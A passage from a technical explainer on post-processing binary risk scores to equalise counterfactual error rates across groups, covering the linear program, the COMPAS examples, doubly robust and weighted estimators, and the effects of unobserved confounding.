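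$$\text{cFPR}(S_\theta,a)=\theta_{a,0}\,\big(1-\text{cFPR}(S,a)\big)+\theta_{a,1}\,\text{cFPR}(S,a).$$

Among the people with $Y^0=1$, a share $\text{cFNR}(S,a)$ had a low-risk label, and each of these people remains a false negative with probability $1-\theta_{a,0}$. The others had a correct high-risk label, which each loses with probability $1-\theta_{a,1}$. This gives

$$\text{cFNR}(S_\theta,a)=(1-\theta_{a,0})\,\text{cFNR}(S,a)+(1-\theta_{a,1})\big(1-\text{cFNR}(S,a)\big).$$

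Mishler and colleagues misprint this formula in one place, writing $\theta_{a,1}$ instead of $1-\theta_{a,1}$, which would give an unchanged score a false-negative rate of 1. Their program and results use the correct coefficients. For black defendants in the COMPAS data, the original cFNR was 0.30, and the method kept 91 per cent of high-risk labels and all low-risk ones. The correct formula gives $0.30+0.09\times0.70=0.36$, which matches their reported figure.

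Subtracting group 1's rates from group 0's makes both gaps linear in $\theta$ as well:

$$\Delta^+(S_\theta)=\theta^T\beta^+,\qquad \Delta^-(S_\theta)=\theta^T\beta^-,$$

where, with $f_a$ short for the original score's cFPR in group $a$ and $m_a$ short for its cFNR,

$$\beta^+=\big(1-f_0,\ f_0,\ -(1-f_1),\ -f_1\big),$$

$$\beta^-=\big(-m_0,\ -(1-m_0),\ m_1,\ 1-m_1\big).$$

The full problem is then

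$$\begin{aligned}\min_\theta\quad &\theta^T\beta\\ \text{subject to}\quad &0\le\theta_{a,s}\le1\ \text{ for all } a,s,\\ &-\epsilon^+\le\theta^T\beta^+\le\epsilon^+,\\ &-\epsilon^-\le\theta^T\beta^-\le\epsilon^-.\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, and with only four unknowns any standard solver can solve it at once. In Hardt's version, both constraint levels are 0. Setting $\epsilon^-$ to 0 and $\epsilon^+$ to 1 equalises the false-negative rates but leaves the false-positive rates unconstrained, a weaker condition that Mishler and colleagues call counterfactual equal opportunity.

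### Why a solution always exists, and why it leaves some labels alone

Some choice of $\theta$ always satisfies the constraints, however strict they are. If all four entries equal $c$, everyone is labelled high risk with probability $c$, regardless of group or score. Both groups then have a false-positive rate of $c$ and a false-negative rate of $1-c$, so both gaps are zero. Setting $c=0$ labels everyone low risk, and setting $c=1$ labels everyone high risk. Both choices always satisfy the constraints, so the best $\theta$ has a loss no higher than the smaller of their two losses, which is 0.4 in the example.

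The best $\theta$ usually contains some zeros and ones. A linear program with a bounded feasible region always has an optimal solution at a corner of that region. With four unknowns, a corner is a point where at least four independent constraints hold exactly. The limits on the two gaps can account for at most two of these. The others must be bounds on individual probabilities, so at least two entries of $\theta$ are 0 or 1.

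The COMPAS solution has this form. Mishler and colleagues limited both gaps to 0.05 and estimated $\theta=(0,\,0.91,\,0.23,\,1)$. This solution never changes a low-risk label for a black defendant or a high-risk label for a white defendant. It changes 9 per cent of black defendants' high-risk labels to low, and 23 per cent of white defendants' low-risk labels to high.

More than one $\theta$ can be optimal. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) gives the case in which half of all people have the bad outcome and the two errors are weighted equally. Adding the same amount to all four entries of an optimal $\theta$ then gives another optimal one, provided that every entry stays between 0 and 1, because the extra false positives exactly offset the false negatives removed. Such a shift is impossible when the score beats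 guessing in both groups, because the best $\theta$ then already contains both a 0 and a 1. Ties also arise when the line of equal loss runs along an edge of the overlap. Tied solutions all satisfy the constraints and have the same total loss, but they may produce different numbers of false positives and false negatives.

### The example in full

With equal cost weights of 1, the coefficients for the invented score are

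$$\beta=(0.075,\,-0.075,\,0.205,\,-0.005),$$
$$\beta^+=(0.6,\,0.4,\,-0.8,\,-0.2),$$
$$\beta^-=(-0.3,\,-0.7,\,0.5,\,0.5).$$

For instance, $\beta_{0,0}$ concerns people in group 0 with a low-risk label. Those with $Y^0=0$ make up $0.5\times0.5\times0.6=0.15$ of the population and those with $Y^0=1$ make up $0.5\times0.5\times0.3=0.075$, so $\beta_{0,0}=0.15-0.075=0.075$. The original score has $\theta=(0,1,0,1)$, so its loss is $-0.075-0.005+0.4=0.32$.

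The signs in $\beta$ show whether the score was worth following. A positive coefficient means that a low-risk label gives a lower expected loss for those people, and a negative one means that a high-risk label does. Here the signs agree with the original labels, so without a constraint on the gaps the program would leave every label unchanged. But the last coefficient is close to zero, because a high-risk label in group 1 is right only slightly more than half the time.

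Exact equality sets both gaps to zero. The geometry showed that group 0 should lose some high-risk labels and gain none, so $\theta_{0,0}=0$. Group 1 should gain some and lose none, so $\theta_{1,1}=1$. Two equations remain:

$$0.4\,\theta_{0,1}-0.8\,\theta_{1,0}=0.2,\qquad 0.7\,\theta_{0,1}-0.5\,\theta_{1,0}=0.5.$$

The first gives $\theta_{0,1}=0.5+2\theta_{1,0}$. Substituting this into the second gives $0.9\,\theta_{1,0}=0.15$, so $\theta_{1,0}=1/6$ and $\theta_{0,1}=5/6$. The solution is

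$$\theta=(0,\ 5/6,\ 1/6,\ 1).$$

The agency changes one in six of group 0's high-risk labels to low and one in six of group 1's low-risk labels to high. (That both fractions are one in six is a coincidence of these numbers.) With 600 people in each group, the average result is:

| | Group 0, before | Group 0, after | Group 1, before | Group 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 120 | 100 | 84 | 140 |
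| Correct high-risk labels | 210 | 175 | 90 | 105 |
| False negatives | 90 | 125 | 90 | 75 |
| Correct low-risk labels | 180 | 200 | 336 | 280 |
| cFPR | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| cFNR | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

The agency changes 55 labels in group 0 and 71 in group 1, or 10.5 per cent of the total. Of these 126 changes, 35 correct a mistake and 91 create one, so mistakes among the 1,200 people rise from 384 to 440 and the loss rises from 0.32 to 0.367. Most changes create mistakes because a coin flip selects correct and incorrect labels in proportion to how common they are, and most of group 1's low-risk labels were correct. Looser constraints would require fewer changes.

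The random changes also affect how often a high-risk label is correct. In group 0, the share of high-risk labels that are correct stays at 64 per cent, because the random changes remove correct and incorrect labels at the same rate. In group 1, the share falls from 52 to 43 per cent, because the new high-risk labels go to people the score had rated as low risk. The groups now have equal error rates, but the gap between these shares has grown from 12 to 21 percentage points, as Chouldechova's equation would lead us to expect when the base rates differ.

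### What the agency needs when a new person arrives

Once the agency has found $\theta$, it needs only a table of four probabilities, one for each combination of group and original label. A clerk looks up the defendant's entry and randomly assigns a high-risk label with that probability, otherwise a low-risk one. Many of the changes are mistakes because the clerk cannot use a defendant's age or record to decide which labels to change.

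With a separate coin toss for each person, the number of changed labels varies. Among the 330 people in group 0 with high-risk labels, 55 labels would change on average, give or take about seven. IBM's *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018), part of a public toolkit for fairness methods, avoids most of this variation. It shuffles a list of people who share a group and a label, then changes the labels of a fixed share of them. This requires a batch of cases, so it doesn't work for a court that sees defendants one at a time.

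Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, object to fixed odds of this kind. They applied Hardt's method to credit scores, deciding at random for anyone whose score fell between two thresholds. A white applicant with a score of 25 had the same 50 per cent chance of a loan as one with a score of 49.5, despite being 6.6 times more likely to default. Some black applicants had a 97.2 per cent chance, which no white applicant was given. Small and colleagues propose odds that rise smoothly with the score.

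An agency that has only a binary label cannot use smoother odds, because it has no finer score to base them on. The second complaint still applies. In the invented example, a person in group 0 with a high-risk label has a one-in-six chance of losing it, while such a person in group 1 has no chance. The method works by treating the groups differently in this way, so an agency that finds this unacceptable cannot use it.

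The table also depends on the groups recorded in the data. Awasthi and colleagues study the case where some group labels in past records are wrong but the agency knows each new person's group correctly. They prove that the corrected score's error-rate gaps are no larger than the original's if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the score. Second, for each outcome, the shares of wrong group labels in the two groups must add up to at most 1, with neither share equal to 1. If either condition fails, even moderately, the correction can make the gaps larger.

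Random errors in the records make the two groups look more alike than they are, so the program corrects too little. Suppose a quarter of the group labels in the invented example were wrong at random. The program would then return roughly $\theta=(0,\,0.92,\,0.09,\,1)$, and the true gaps would fall from 20 percentage points to a little over nine, although they would be zero when measured with the recorded labels. Awasthi and colleagues prove their result for observed outcomes, but the algebra is the same for $Y^0$ when the agency knows the program's coefficients.

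### Other versions of the program

Software does not always minimise the loss the user has in mind. IBM's code has the same four unknowns and requires exact equality, but it minimises the sum of the groups' false-positive and false-negative rates, regardless of how many people each rate covers. This does not change the answer in the invented example, but it would if the bad outcome were rare. If only 10 per cent of each group had $Y^0=1$ and the error rates stayed the same, the equalised point (1/3, 7/12) would have a loss of 0.342, while labelling everyone low risk would have a loss of only 0.1. Minimising IBM's objective would still give the equalised point, because it in effect gives a false negative nine times the weight of a false positive. That weighting may be sensible for a rare and serious harm, but the user should know about it.

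Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that popular software packages lacked an efficient way to equalise error rates approximately, with a small gap allowed. They released a linear program for this in a Python package called error-parity.

Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, return to the geometric approach and solve for the error rates directly. Their program picks a point in each group's reachable region, and a second step finds random changes that produce those rates. To handle more than two groups, the program also chooses a central value for each rate and keeps every group within half the permitted gap of that value. For example, if the permitted gap is 0.05 and the central value is 0.30, every group's rate must lie between 0.275 and 0.325, so no two groups can differ by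 more than 0.05.

A finer score usually allows several ways to reach the same point, and Jiang and Dobriban choose the one that changes the fewest predictions on average. A binary score that is better than guessing allows only one, since each point in its parallelogram corresponds to exactly one pair of probabilities. Jiang and Dobriban's method can also limit gaps in the share of high-risk labels that are correct, the quantity Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. That share is a ratio of linear expressions, so the problem is no longer a linear program. They therefore fix the central value of the share, solve the resulting linear program, and repeat this over a grid of possible values.

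## Estimating the change rates from records of past decisions

The linear program uses the input score's error rates and the coefficients of the loss, all of which depend on $Y^0$. An agency has to estimate them from past cases. For each person, it needs the group $A$, the input score $S$, the decision $D$, the observed outcome $Y$ and covariates $X$, such as age, charge and criminal record. The covariates are used to make detained and released people comparable, and need not be the same as the score's inputs.

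### Three assumptions about the records

Mishler and colleagues rely on three assumptions that are standard in research on causes and effects.

Consistency means that a person's recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision that person actually got:

$$Y = D\,Y^1+(1-D)\,Y^0.$$

One assumption is that if a judge releases Carl, his record shows his outcome under release, $Y^0$. This assumption fails when one defendant's outcome depends on what happens to another. If Carl steals cars only with his cousin, for example, whether police arrest him again depends on whether the judge also released the cousin, so Carl has no single $Y^0$.

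Positivity means that everyone had some chance of going without the intervention. If judges detain every defendant charged with murder, the records contain no data on what such defendants would do if released. People whom judges always release cause no difficulty, since their $Y^0$ is on record. Mishler and colleagues removed from the Allegheny County hotline data the roughly 20 per cent of calls that had an estimated chance of investigation above 99 per cent. Their results changed little when they left those calls in.

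Ignorability is the demanding one:

$$Y^0\perp D\mid A,X,S.$$

Among defendants with the same group, covariates and score, the judge's decision must be unrelated to what the defendant would do if released. This holds if judges base decisions only on the recorded facts and on factors unrelated to risk, such as how full the jail is that day. It fails if a judge detains a defendant for threatening a witness and nobody records the threat.

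Mishler and colleagues consider ignorability plausible, even with few covariates, if the score largely drives the decisions. The best records come from judges who follow the score closely but still depart from it fairly often. If judges detained everyone with a high-risk label, the records would contain no released person with that label, and positivity would fail.

### Replacing the missing outcomes with averages

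Two functions describe the past decisions and outcomes:

$$\mu_0(A,X,S)=E[Y\mid A,X,S,D=0],\qquad \pi(A,X,S)=P(D=1\mid A,X,S).$$

The first is the rate of the bad outcome among untreated people with given characteristics. The second is the propensity score, the probability of intervention for people with those characteristics.

To express the counterfactual false-positive rate in these terms, start from its definition and write it as a ratio of averages, where $\mathbb 1\{A=a\}$ is 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else:

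$$\text{cFPR}(S,a)=\frac{P(S=1,Y^0=0,A=a)}{P(Y^0=0,A=a)}=\frac{E[S(1-Y^0)\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]}{E[(1-Y^0)\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]}.$$

The records lack $Y^0$ for detained people, but they do reveal its average among people with the same characteristics:

$$E[Y^0\mid A,X,S]=E[Y^0\mid A,X,S,D=0]=E[Y\mid A,X,S,D=0]=\mu_0.$$

The first step uses ignorability and the second uses consistency. Positivity ensures that there are untreated people to average over. Putting $\mu_0$ in place of $Y^0$ gives

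$$\text{cFPR}(S,a)=\frac{E[S(1-\mu_0)\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]}{E[(1-\mu_0)\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]},\qquad \text{cFNR}(S,a)=\frac{E[(1-S)\mu_0\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]}{E[\mu_0\,\mathbb 1\{A=a\}]}.$$

The same substitution gives the coefficients of the loss:

$$\beta_{a,s}=E\big[\mathbb 1\{A=a,S=s\}\,(w^+-(w^++w^-)\mu_0)\big].$$

In an invented example, 100 defendants share a group, a score and all covariates. Judges detained 40 of them, so $\pi=0.4$, and released 60. Police arrested 18 of the 60 again, so $\mu_0=0.3$. Under ignorability, the detained defendants would have been arrested at the same rate if released. That makes 12 of the 40, so 30 of the 100 defendants have $Y^0=1$.

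Real records seldom contain 100 people who match on everything, so the agency has to fit a statistical model of $\mu_0$ to the released defendants and use it to predict for everyone. The plug-in estimator puts these predictions into the formulas above and averages over the sample, so any error in the model carries over to the estimated error rates. If the model predicted 0.5 for each of the 100 defendants, the plug-in estimator would count 50 of them as future arrests instead of 30.

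### The doubly robust correction

Mishler and colleagues replace $\mu_0$ in the formulas with

$$\phi=\frac{1-D}{1-\pi}\,(Y-\mu_0)+\mu_0.$$

The last term is the prediction, and the first term corrects it using the prediction errors for released people, whose outcomes are on record. Dividing by $1-\pi$ scales those errors up so that each released person also represents similar people whom judges detained.

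For a released defendant who was arrested again, $\phi$ is $0.7/0.6+0.3$, or about 1.47. For a released defendant who was not, it is $-0.3/0.6+0.3=-0.2$. For a detained defendant, the correction is zero and $\phi$ is 0.3. A value of 1.47 can't be one person's probability, but only the average matters. The values for the 100 defendants sum to $18\times1.47+42\times(-0.2)+40\times0.3$, which is 30, the correct total.

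The benefit appears when the models are wrong. Suppose the outcome model predicts 0.5 instead of 0.3, or the decision model gives a propensity of 0.2 instead of 0.4:

| Outcome model | Decision model | Plug-in estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.3) | Right (0.4) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (0.5) | Right (0.4) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Right (0.3) | Wrong (0.2) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wrong (0.5) | Wrong (0.2) | 0.50 | 0.35 |

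One correct model is enough, and with two wrong ones the error here is 0.05 instead of 0.2. To see why, write $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\pi$ for the fitted models and average $\hat\phi$ over people with the same characteristics. A share $1-\pi$ of them went untreated, and their outcomes average $\mu_0$, so the average of $\hat\phi$ is

$$\frac{1-\pi}{1-\hat\pi}(\mu_0-\hat\mu_0)+\hat\mu_0.$$

Subtracting the true value $\mu_0$ leaves the bias:

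$$\frac{(\mu_0-\hat\mu_0)(\hat\pi-\pi)}{1-\hat\pi}.$$

This is the product of the two models' errors, divided by the estimated chance of going untreated. In the last row of the table, it is $(-0.2)(-0.2)/0.8=0.05$.

A small denominator can magnify the bias. With a propensity estimate of 0.9 and the same wrong outcome model, the bias would be $-1$, and the estimated share of future arrests would be $-0.7$. The doubly robust estimate is then far worse than the plug-in one. Mishler and colleagues rule out estimated propensities too close to 1, and an agency can meet this condition by capping its estimates.

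The method suits machine learning because its bias depends on the product of the two models' errors. The errors of flexible models usually shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records, and the error of a plug-in estimate shrinks at the same slow rate. But if both models' errors shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, their product shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. With 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, that means an error of 0.1 in each model and a bias of about 0.01. Models can reach the $n^{-1/4}$ rate if the true functions are smooth enough relative to the number of covariates. Mishler and Kennedy (2021) obtain similar rates in *FADE* for predictors that combine several models.

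### Separate records for the models and the averages

A flexible model partly memorises the cases it learned from. Its prediction errors on those cases are too small, so a correction based on them would be too small as well. Mishler and colleagues avoid this by splitting the records into four parts:

1. The agency fits $\hat\mu_0$ and $\hat\pi$ on the first part.
2. It calculates $\hat\phi$ for the people in the second part, averages to get the coefficients, and solves the linear program for $\hat\theta$.
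3. It fits fresh versions of both models on the third part.
4. It uses them on the fourth part to estimate the loss and error-rate gaps that $\hat\theta$ produces.

The last two steps matter because the program picked $\hat\theta$ to look good on the second part. Testing it there would flatter it.

Splitting wastes records, since each person contributes to only one step. Cross-fitting recovers most of the loss by swapping the roles of the parts and averaging the results. For the COMPAS data, Mishler and colleagues put half of the 5,278 defendants in a training set and divided it into five folds. They fitted random forests on four folds and computed $\hat\theta$ on the remaining one, repeated this with each fold held out in turn, and averaged the five estimates. They did the same with the test half.

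### What the theorems promise

Because the agency solves the program with estimated coefficients, its answer $\hat\theta$ differs from the best one, $\theta^*$. Two quantities measure the consequences. The loss gap is $\mathcal L(S_{\hat\theta})-\mathcal L(S_{\theta^*})$. It can be negative, since a score that breaks the true limits may be more accurate than any score that respects them. The excess unfairness is the amount by which a true gap exceeds its limit. For false positives it is

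$$\text{UF}^+=\max\{|\Delta^+(S_{\hat\theta})|-\epsilon^+,\;0\}.$$

Mishler and colleagues prove that both quantities shrink at least as fast as the errors in the estimated coefficients. For unfairness, the true and estimated gaps differ by $\theta^T(\beta^+-\hat\beta^+)$ for any $\theta$. The four entries of $\theta$ are at most 1, so $\theta$ has length at most 2, and the gaps differ by at most twice the length of the coefficient error. If that length is 0.01, the true gap can exceed the limit by no more than 0.02.

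Combining this with the product of errors gives the main result. If the product shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$, the loss gap and the excess unfairness do too, so quadrupling the number of records halves them. The theorems do not cover $\hat\theta$ itself, because very different tables of probabilities can perform almost equally well.

They also do not guarantee that the true gap will be within the limit in any one sample. When a constraint binds, the estimated gap equals the limit, so the true gap will often be slightly above it. An agency that must keep the true gap within 0.05 should set the program's limit lower than that.

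A further theorem covers the fourth part of the records. For a fixed $\theta$, the estimates of the loss, the error rates and the gaps are approximately normally distributed around the true values in large samples, provided the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. A 95 per cent confidence interval is then the estimate plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat v/n}$, where $\hat v$ is the sample variance of a quantity called the influence function, which measures how much each person moves the estimate. (The published formula omits the square root of the variance.)

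The influence function for the false-negative rate also contains a misprint. Mishler and colleagues print $S-\text{cFNR}(S,0)$ where the formula should have $(1-S)-\text{cFNR}(S,a)$. The correct version is

$$h_a=(\theta_{a,1}-\theta_{a,0})\,\frac{\mathbb 1\{A=a\}\,\phi\,\big((1-S)-\text{cFNR}(S,a)\big)}{E[\mathbb 1\{A=a\}\,\phi]}.$$

An influence function must have mean zero. This one does, because the cFNR is the average of $1-S$ weighted by $\phi$. The printed one has mean zero only if the cFNR is one half or $\theta$ does not depend on the score. The error affects the width of the intervals. For group 0 in the previous section's invented example, with a cFNR of 0.3 and every outcome on record, the printed formula would make the interval about 25 per cent too wide.

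Even correct intervals can be wide. After the correction with limits of 0.05, the estimated gap in the cFNR for the COMPAS data was −0.05, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.02. Even with about 2,600 test cases, the interval included gaps more than twice the limit. (The published table swaps the labels of the two gaps, as the rates for each group show.)

### How the estimates performed in simulations

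Mishler and colleagues tested the theorems on simulated people whose true $\mu_0$ they knew. They trained a score on observed outcomes and let it influence later decisions, as a real score would. They then corrected it, limiting the false-positive gap to 0.10 and the false-negative gap to 0.20. They ran the procedure 500 times at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000, and measured the true performance on a separate sample of 500,000.

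With the doubly robust estimator, the loss approached that of the best fair score and the excess unfairness approached zero, both at the $1/\sqrt n$ rate. With the plug-in estimator, both converged more slowly. The comparison is fair but limited, because Mishler and colleagues added random noise, shrinking at about the $n^{-1/4}$ rate, to the true outcome and decision functions instead of fitting models of them. The simulation confirms what happens if the models' errors shrink that fast, but does not test whether the errors of models fitted to court records would.

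A second set of simulations checked the confidence intervals for one arbitrary choice, $\theta=(0.74,\,1,\,0,\,0.8)$. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of runs. The actual percentages at the three largest sample sizes were:

| Quantity | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=5{,}000$ | $n=20{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 84 | 84 | 85 |
| Loss change | 94 | 71 | 78 |
| cFPR, group 0 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
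| cFPR, group 1 | 95 | 96 | 57 |
| cFNR, group 0 | 99 | 92 | 93 |
| cFNR, group 1 | 100 | 98 | 71 |
| Gap in cFPR | 99 | 97 | 92 |
| Gap in cFNR | 99 | 94 | 94 |

Mishler and colleagues point out that median coverage across all sample sizes is 95 per cent, and that a guarantee for large samples need not hold everywhere. That would explain low coverage in small samples, but the lowest coverage, 57 per cent, came with the largest sample. A likely cause is a small bias that shrinks more slowly than the intervals. Intervals at a sample size of 20,000 are about half as wide as at 5,000, so a bias too small to matter at 5,000 can put the true value outside the interval at 20,000.

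The intervals for the two gaps were fairly reliable, but those for the loss and the loss change were not. On this evidence, an agency can trust its estimate of the corrected score's fairness more than its estimate of the accuracy lost through the correction.

### Error rates above 1 or below 0

Since $\phi$ can be negative or greater than 1, an estimated error rate can be too. Suppose a group has four people, all with $\mu_0=0.3$ and $\pi=0.4$. Three have high-risk labels and are in jail, so each has $1-\phi=0.7$. The fourth has a low-risk label, went free and was arrested again, so $1-\phi=-0.47$. The estimated false-positive rate is $2.1/(2.1-0.47)$, or 129 per cent. This is less likely in larger groups, but small groups and propensities near 1 are common.

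Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, avoid the problem by dropping the outcome model. They use only the untreated people and give each a weight of $1/(1-\hat\pi)$:

$$\widehat{\text{cFPR}}(S,a)=\frac{\sum_i (1-D_i)\,S_i\,(1-Y_i)\,\mathbb 1\{A_i=a\}/(1-\hat\pi_i)}{\sum_i (1-D_i)\,(1-Y_i)\,\mathbb 1\{A_i=a\}/(1-\hat\pi_i)}.$$

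The formula for the cFNR has $1-S_i$ in place of $S_i$ and $Y_i$ in place of $1-Y_i$. No term is negative, and every term in the numerator also appears in the denominator, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. Of the 100 matching defendants, the 60 who were released each count as 1.67 people, so the 18 arrests again count as 30.

This approach makes the estimates depend entirely on the decision model. When Wastvedt and colleagues gave that model distorted versions of the covariates, the estimated error rates for individual groups were biased. The biases cancelled in their summary measure, but they warn that this will not usually happen. Flexible machine learning models also fail to meet the estimator's theoretical conditions, because their errors shrink slowly as the sample grows and there is no second model to compensate.

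Weights can also become extreme. A released defendant with a propensity of 0.95 counts as 20 people, so one unusual case can change a group's rate a lot. The estimator also requires untreated people with every combination of label and outcome in each group. It is undefined for the four-person group because the only released person was arrested, which makes both sums zero.

Wastvedt and colleagues accept this drawback because they work in medicine, where doctors often decide on treatment by well-known rules and the course of a disease is harder to model. Judges' decisions may be less predictable. The paper's supplement also gives a doubly robust version that stays between 0 and 1, for users who can model both decisions and outcomes.

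They applied the weighted estimator to a COVID-19 risk score, using records of 3,519 hospital patients. The treatment was transfer to a hospital reserved for COVID-19 patients, and the outcome was readmission or death within 30 days. They excluded 19 patients with propensities above 0.7. Most of the unfairness they found was between older and younger patients. The sample of younger black patients was too small to give a confidence interval for the false-negative rate.

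### When judges know things the records lack

All three estimators assume ignorability, and none of them can be used to detect when it fails. Suppose the judges of the 100 matching defendants saw something in court that nobody recorded, and used it well enough that 24 of the 40 people they detained would have been arrested if released, instead of 12. The true number with $Y^0=1$ is then 42, but the plug-in, doubly robust and weighted estimators would all still give 30 per 100, however many such defendants the records contained.

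The fairness guarantee fails with them. In the invented example of the previous section, group 0 had 330 people with high-risk labels, and the agency believed that 210 of them had $Y^0=1$, or 64 per cent. Suppose judges had released half of the 330, and 64 per cent of those were arrested, but the half they detained were riskier, with a true rate of 84 per cent. The correct number is then 243. Assume that every other estimate was right. The agency removes one in six of group 0's high-risk labels and adds high-risk labels in group 1, as before:

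| After the correction | What the agency believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, group 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| cFPR, group 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| cFNR, group 0 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| cFNR, group 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The agency thinks it has equalised both error rates, but group 1 now has more errors of both types. The score's original gap in false positives was about 13 percentage points, not 20, so the agency overcorrected. If judges had known more about group 1 instead, the errors would have been different. The agency can't detect the problem from the confidence intervals, because they measure only sampling uncertainty. More records would narrow the intervals but leave the estimate wrong.

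This is a serious doubt about the COMPAS results. The covariates were sex, age in three bands, the number of prior crimes, and whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony. A judge at a bail hearing knows far more. The data also do not show who was released before trial, so Mishler and colleagues inferred it by counting anyone who left jail within three days as released. They present the analysis as an illustration and decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS.

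### Bounds and sensitivity analyses

Without ignorability, an agency can still work out a range for the error rates. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, describe the hidden information by one quantity, the difference in risk between treated and untreated people who look alike in the records:

$$\delta(x)=P(Y^0=1\mid D=1,x)-P(Y^0=1\mid D=0,x).$$

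Here $x$ stands for all the recorded characteristics. The true risk is $\mu_0(x)+\pi(x)\,\delta(x)$. In the example where judges used what they saw in court, $\delta$ is $0.6-0.3=0.3$, and the risk is $0.3+0.4\times0.3=0.42$. Ignorability implies that $\delta$ is zero.

If the agency assumes nothing about $\delta$, between 0 and all 40 of the detained defendants might have been arrested, and the risk lies between 0.18 and 0.58. This range is valid but seldom useful. Rambachan and colleagues offer three ways to narrow it.

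The simplest approach is to limit the ratio of the two risks. If we assume that detained people are between two-thirds and one and a half times as risky as similar released people, the range shrinks to between 0.26 and 0.36. This range excludes the true value of 0.42 because the people these judges detained were twice as risky.

A lender can also use a related outcome that it observes for everyone. Someone who was refused a mortgage may still have a credit card, and a default on the card is some evidence that they would have defaulted on the mortgage. This requires card defaults to be as informative about mortgage defaults for refused applicants as for accepted ones.

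Courts that assign cases to judges at random have a better option. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 matching defendants, and 35 of those released are arrested. The outcomes of the ten detained defendants are unknown, so the risk among all 100 is between 0.35 and 0.45. The same range applies to other judges' defendants because random assignment makes their risk the same on average. How narrow the range is depends on how many defendants the most lenient judges release.

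Error rates are harder to bound than risks because $\delta$ affects both the numerator and the denominator. Rambachan and colleagues show that a standard linear-programming solver can still compute the highest and lowest possible values. In their simulations, the two-thirds to one-and-a-half limit put a score's true-positive rate between 0.50 and 0.54, a range narrow enough to be useful. They also applied the framework to personal loans at a large Australian bank. If hidden information is ignored, the benchmark credit score appears more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated the "breakdown" level, the amount of hidden information at which that difference would disappear.

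The same idea can be applied to a corrected risk score. In the example with 330 high-risk labels, the true gap in false positives stays within five percentage points as long as the detained half are less than about 16.5 points riskier than the released half. An agency could publish this 16.5-point limit beside its results and let people who know the courts judge whether it is safe to assume the difference is smaller.

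A benchmark for the figure would help, and *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses a recorded risk factor as one. The study asked whether patients of different races who would have died of COVID-19 without treatment were equally likely to get the drug Paxlovid. Unlike courts, the researchers had data from before the drug existed, when every outcome was an untreated one. If the underlying risk has stayed the same, such data show how many people need treatment, though not which ones. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. Only ten patients would survive untreated, so at least 40 of the 90 who needed the drug must have received it, whatever the doctors knew.

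For Paxlovid these bounds were too wide to be useful, because few patients would have died. So Byun and colleagues added a limit, $\gamma$, on how much the chance of treatment could differ between patients who looked alike but had different $Y^0$. Among patients who would have died, black patients had a lower treatment rate than white patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.11, and a lower rate than Asian patients for any $\gamma$ up to 1.21. Having diabetes changed a patient's estimated chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. Byun and colleagues conclude that a hidden factor no stronger than diabetes could not explain the disparities. But a hidden factor only slightly stronger than diabetes might explain the disparity between black and white patients.

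A limit on hidden information remains an assumption, however well chosen. *Hidden Tails* (2026), on evaluating predictions when some outcomes are missing, stresses that such a limit does not by itself identify a causal effect. It also distinguishes outcomes that happened but are missing from a file, which better record-keeping could recover, from outcomes that never happened, such as repayment by an applicant whom the bank turned down. A method that passes a test on outcomes that happened but were hidden may therefore still fail for rejected applicants or detained defendants.

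Some questions about fairness can be answered without such a limit. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by whether both groups get each decision equally often, the independence criterion. They can test whether an algorithm in use could be among the best available for some possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This works because independence can be measured without knowing $Y^0$. Equalized odds, however, compares people with the same $Y^0$, so the missing outcomes affect the measure of fairness as well as accuracy.

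## How much accuracy is lost as the constraints tighten

After estimating its coefficients, an agency still has to choose the constraint levels, which determine how much accuracy is lost. In the invented example with 1,200 people, exact equality raised the number of mistakes from 384 to 440. Looser limits on the gaps in error rates reduce accuracy less, and the loss follows a curve with the same general shape for every score.

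### The shape of the curve

Let $V(\epsilon^+,\epsilon^-)$ be the lowest loss that any derived predictor can reach within the two limits. Loosening a limit cannot raise $V$, because every $\theta$ that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one.

The curve is also convex, which means that each equal step towards equality adds at least as much loss as the step before. Suppose an agency has the best $\theta$ for limits of 0 and the best $\theta$ for limits of 0.1, and tosses a fair coin for each person to decide which of the two tables to use. This is the same as using the average of the tables. The gaps average too, so neither exceeds 0.05, and the loss is halfway between the two original losses. The best $\theta$ for limits of 0.05 must do at least as well as this mixture, so its loss is no higher than that midpoint.

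The curve consists of straight segments. The program has an optimal $\theta$ at a corner of the permitted region, and as a limit changes, that corner moves along a straight line. The loss is linear in $\theta$, so it changes at a constant rate until a different set of constraints determines the corner, which puts a kink in the curve.

There is a ceiling as well. Giving everyone the same label satisfies any limits, so

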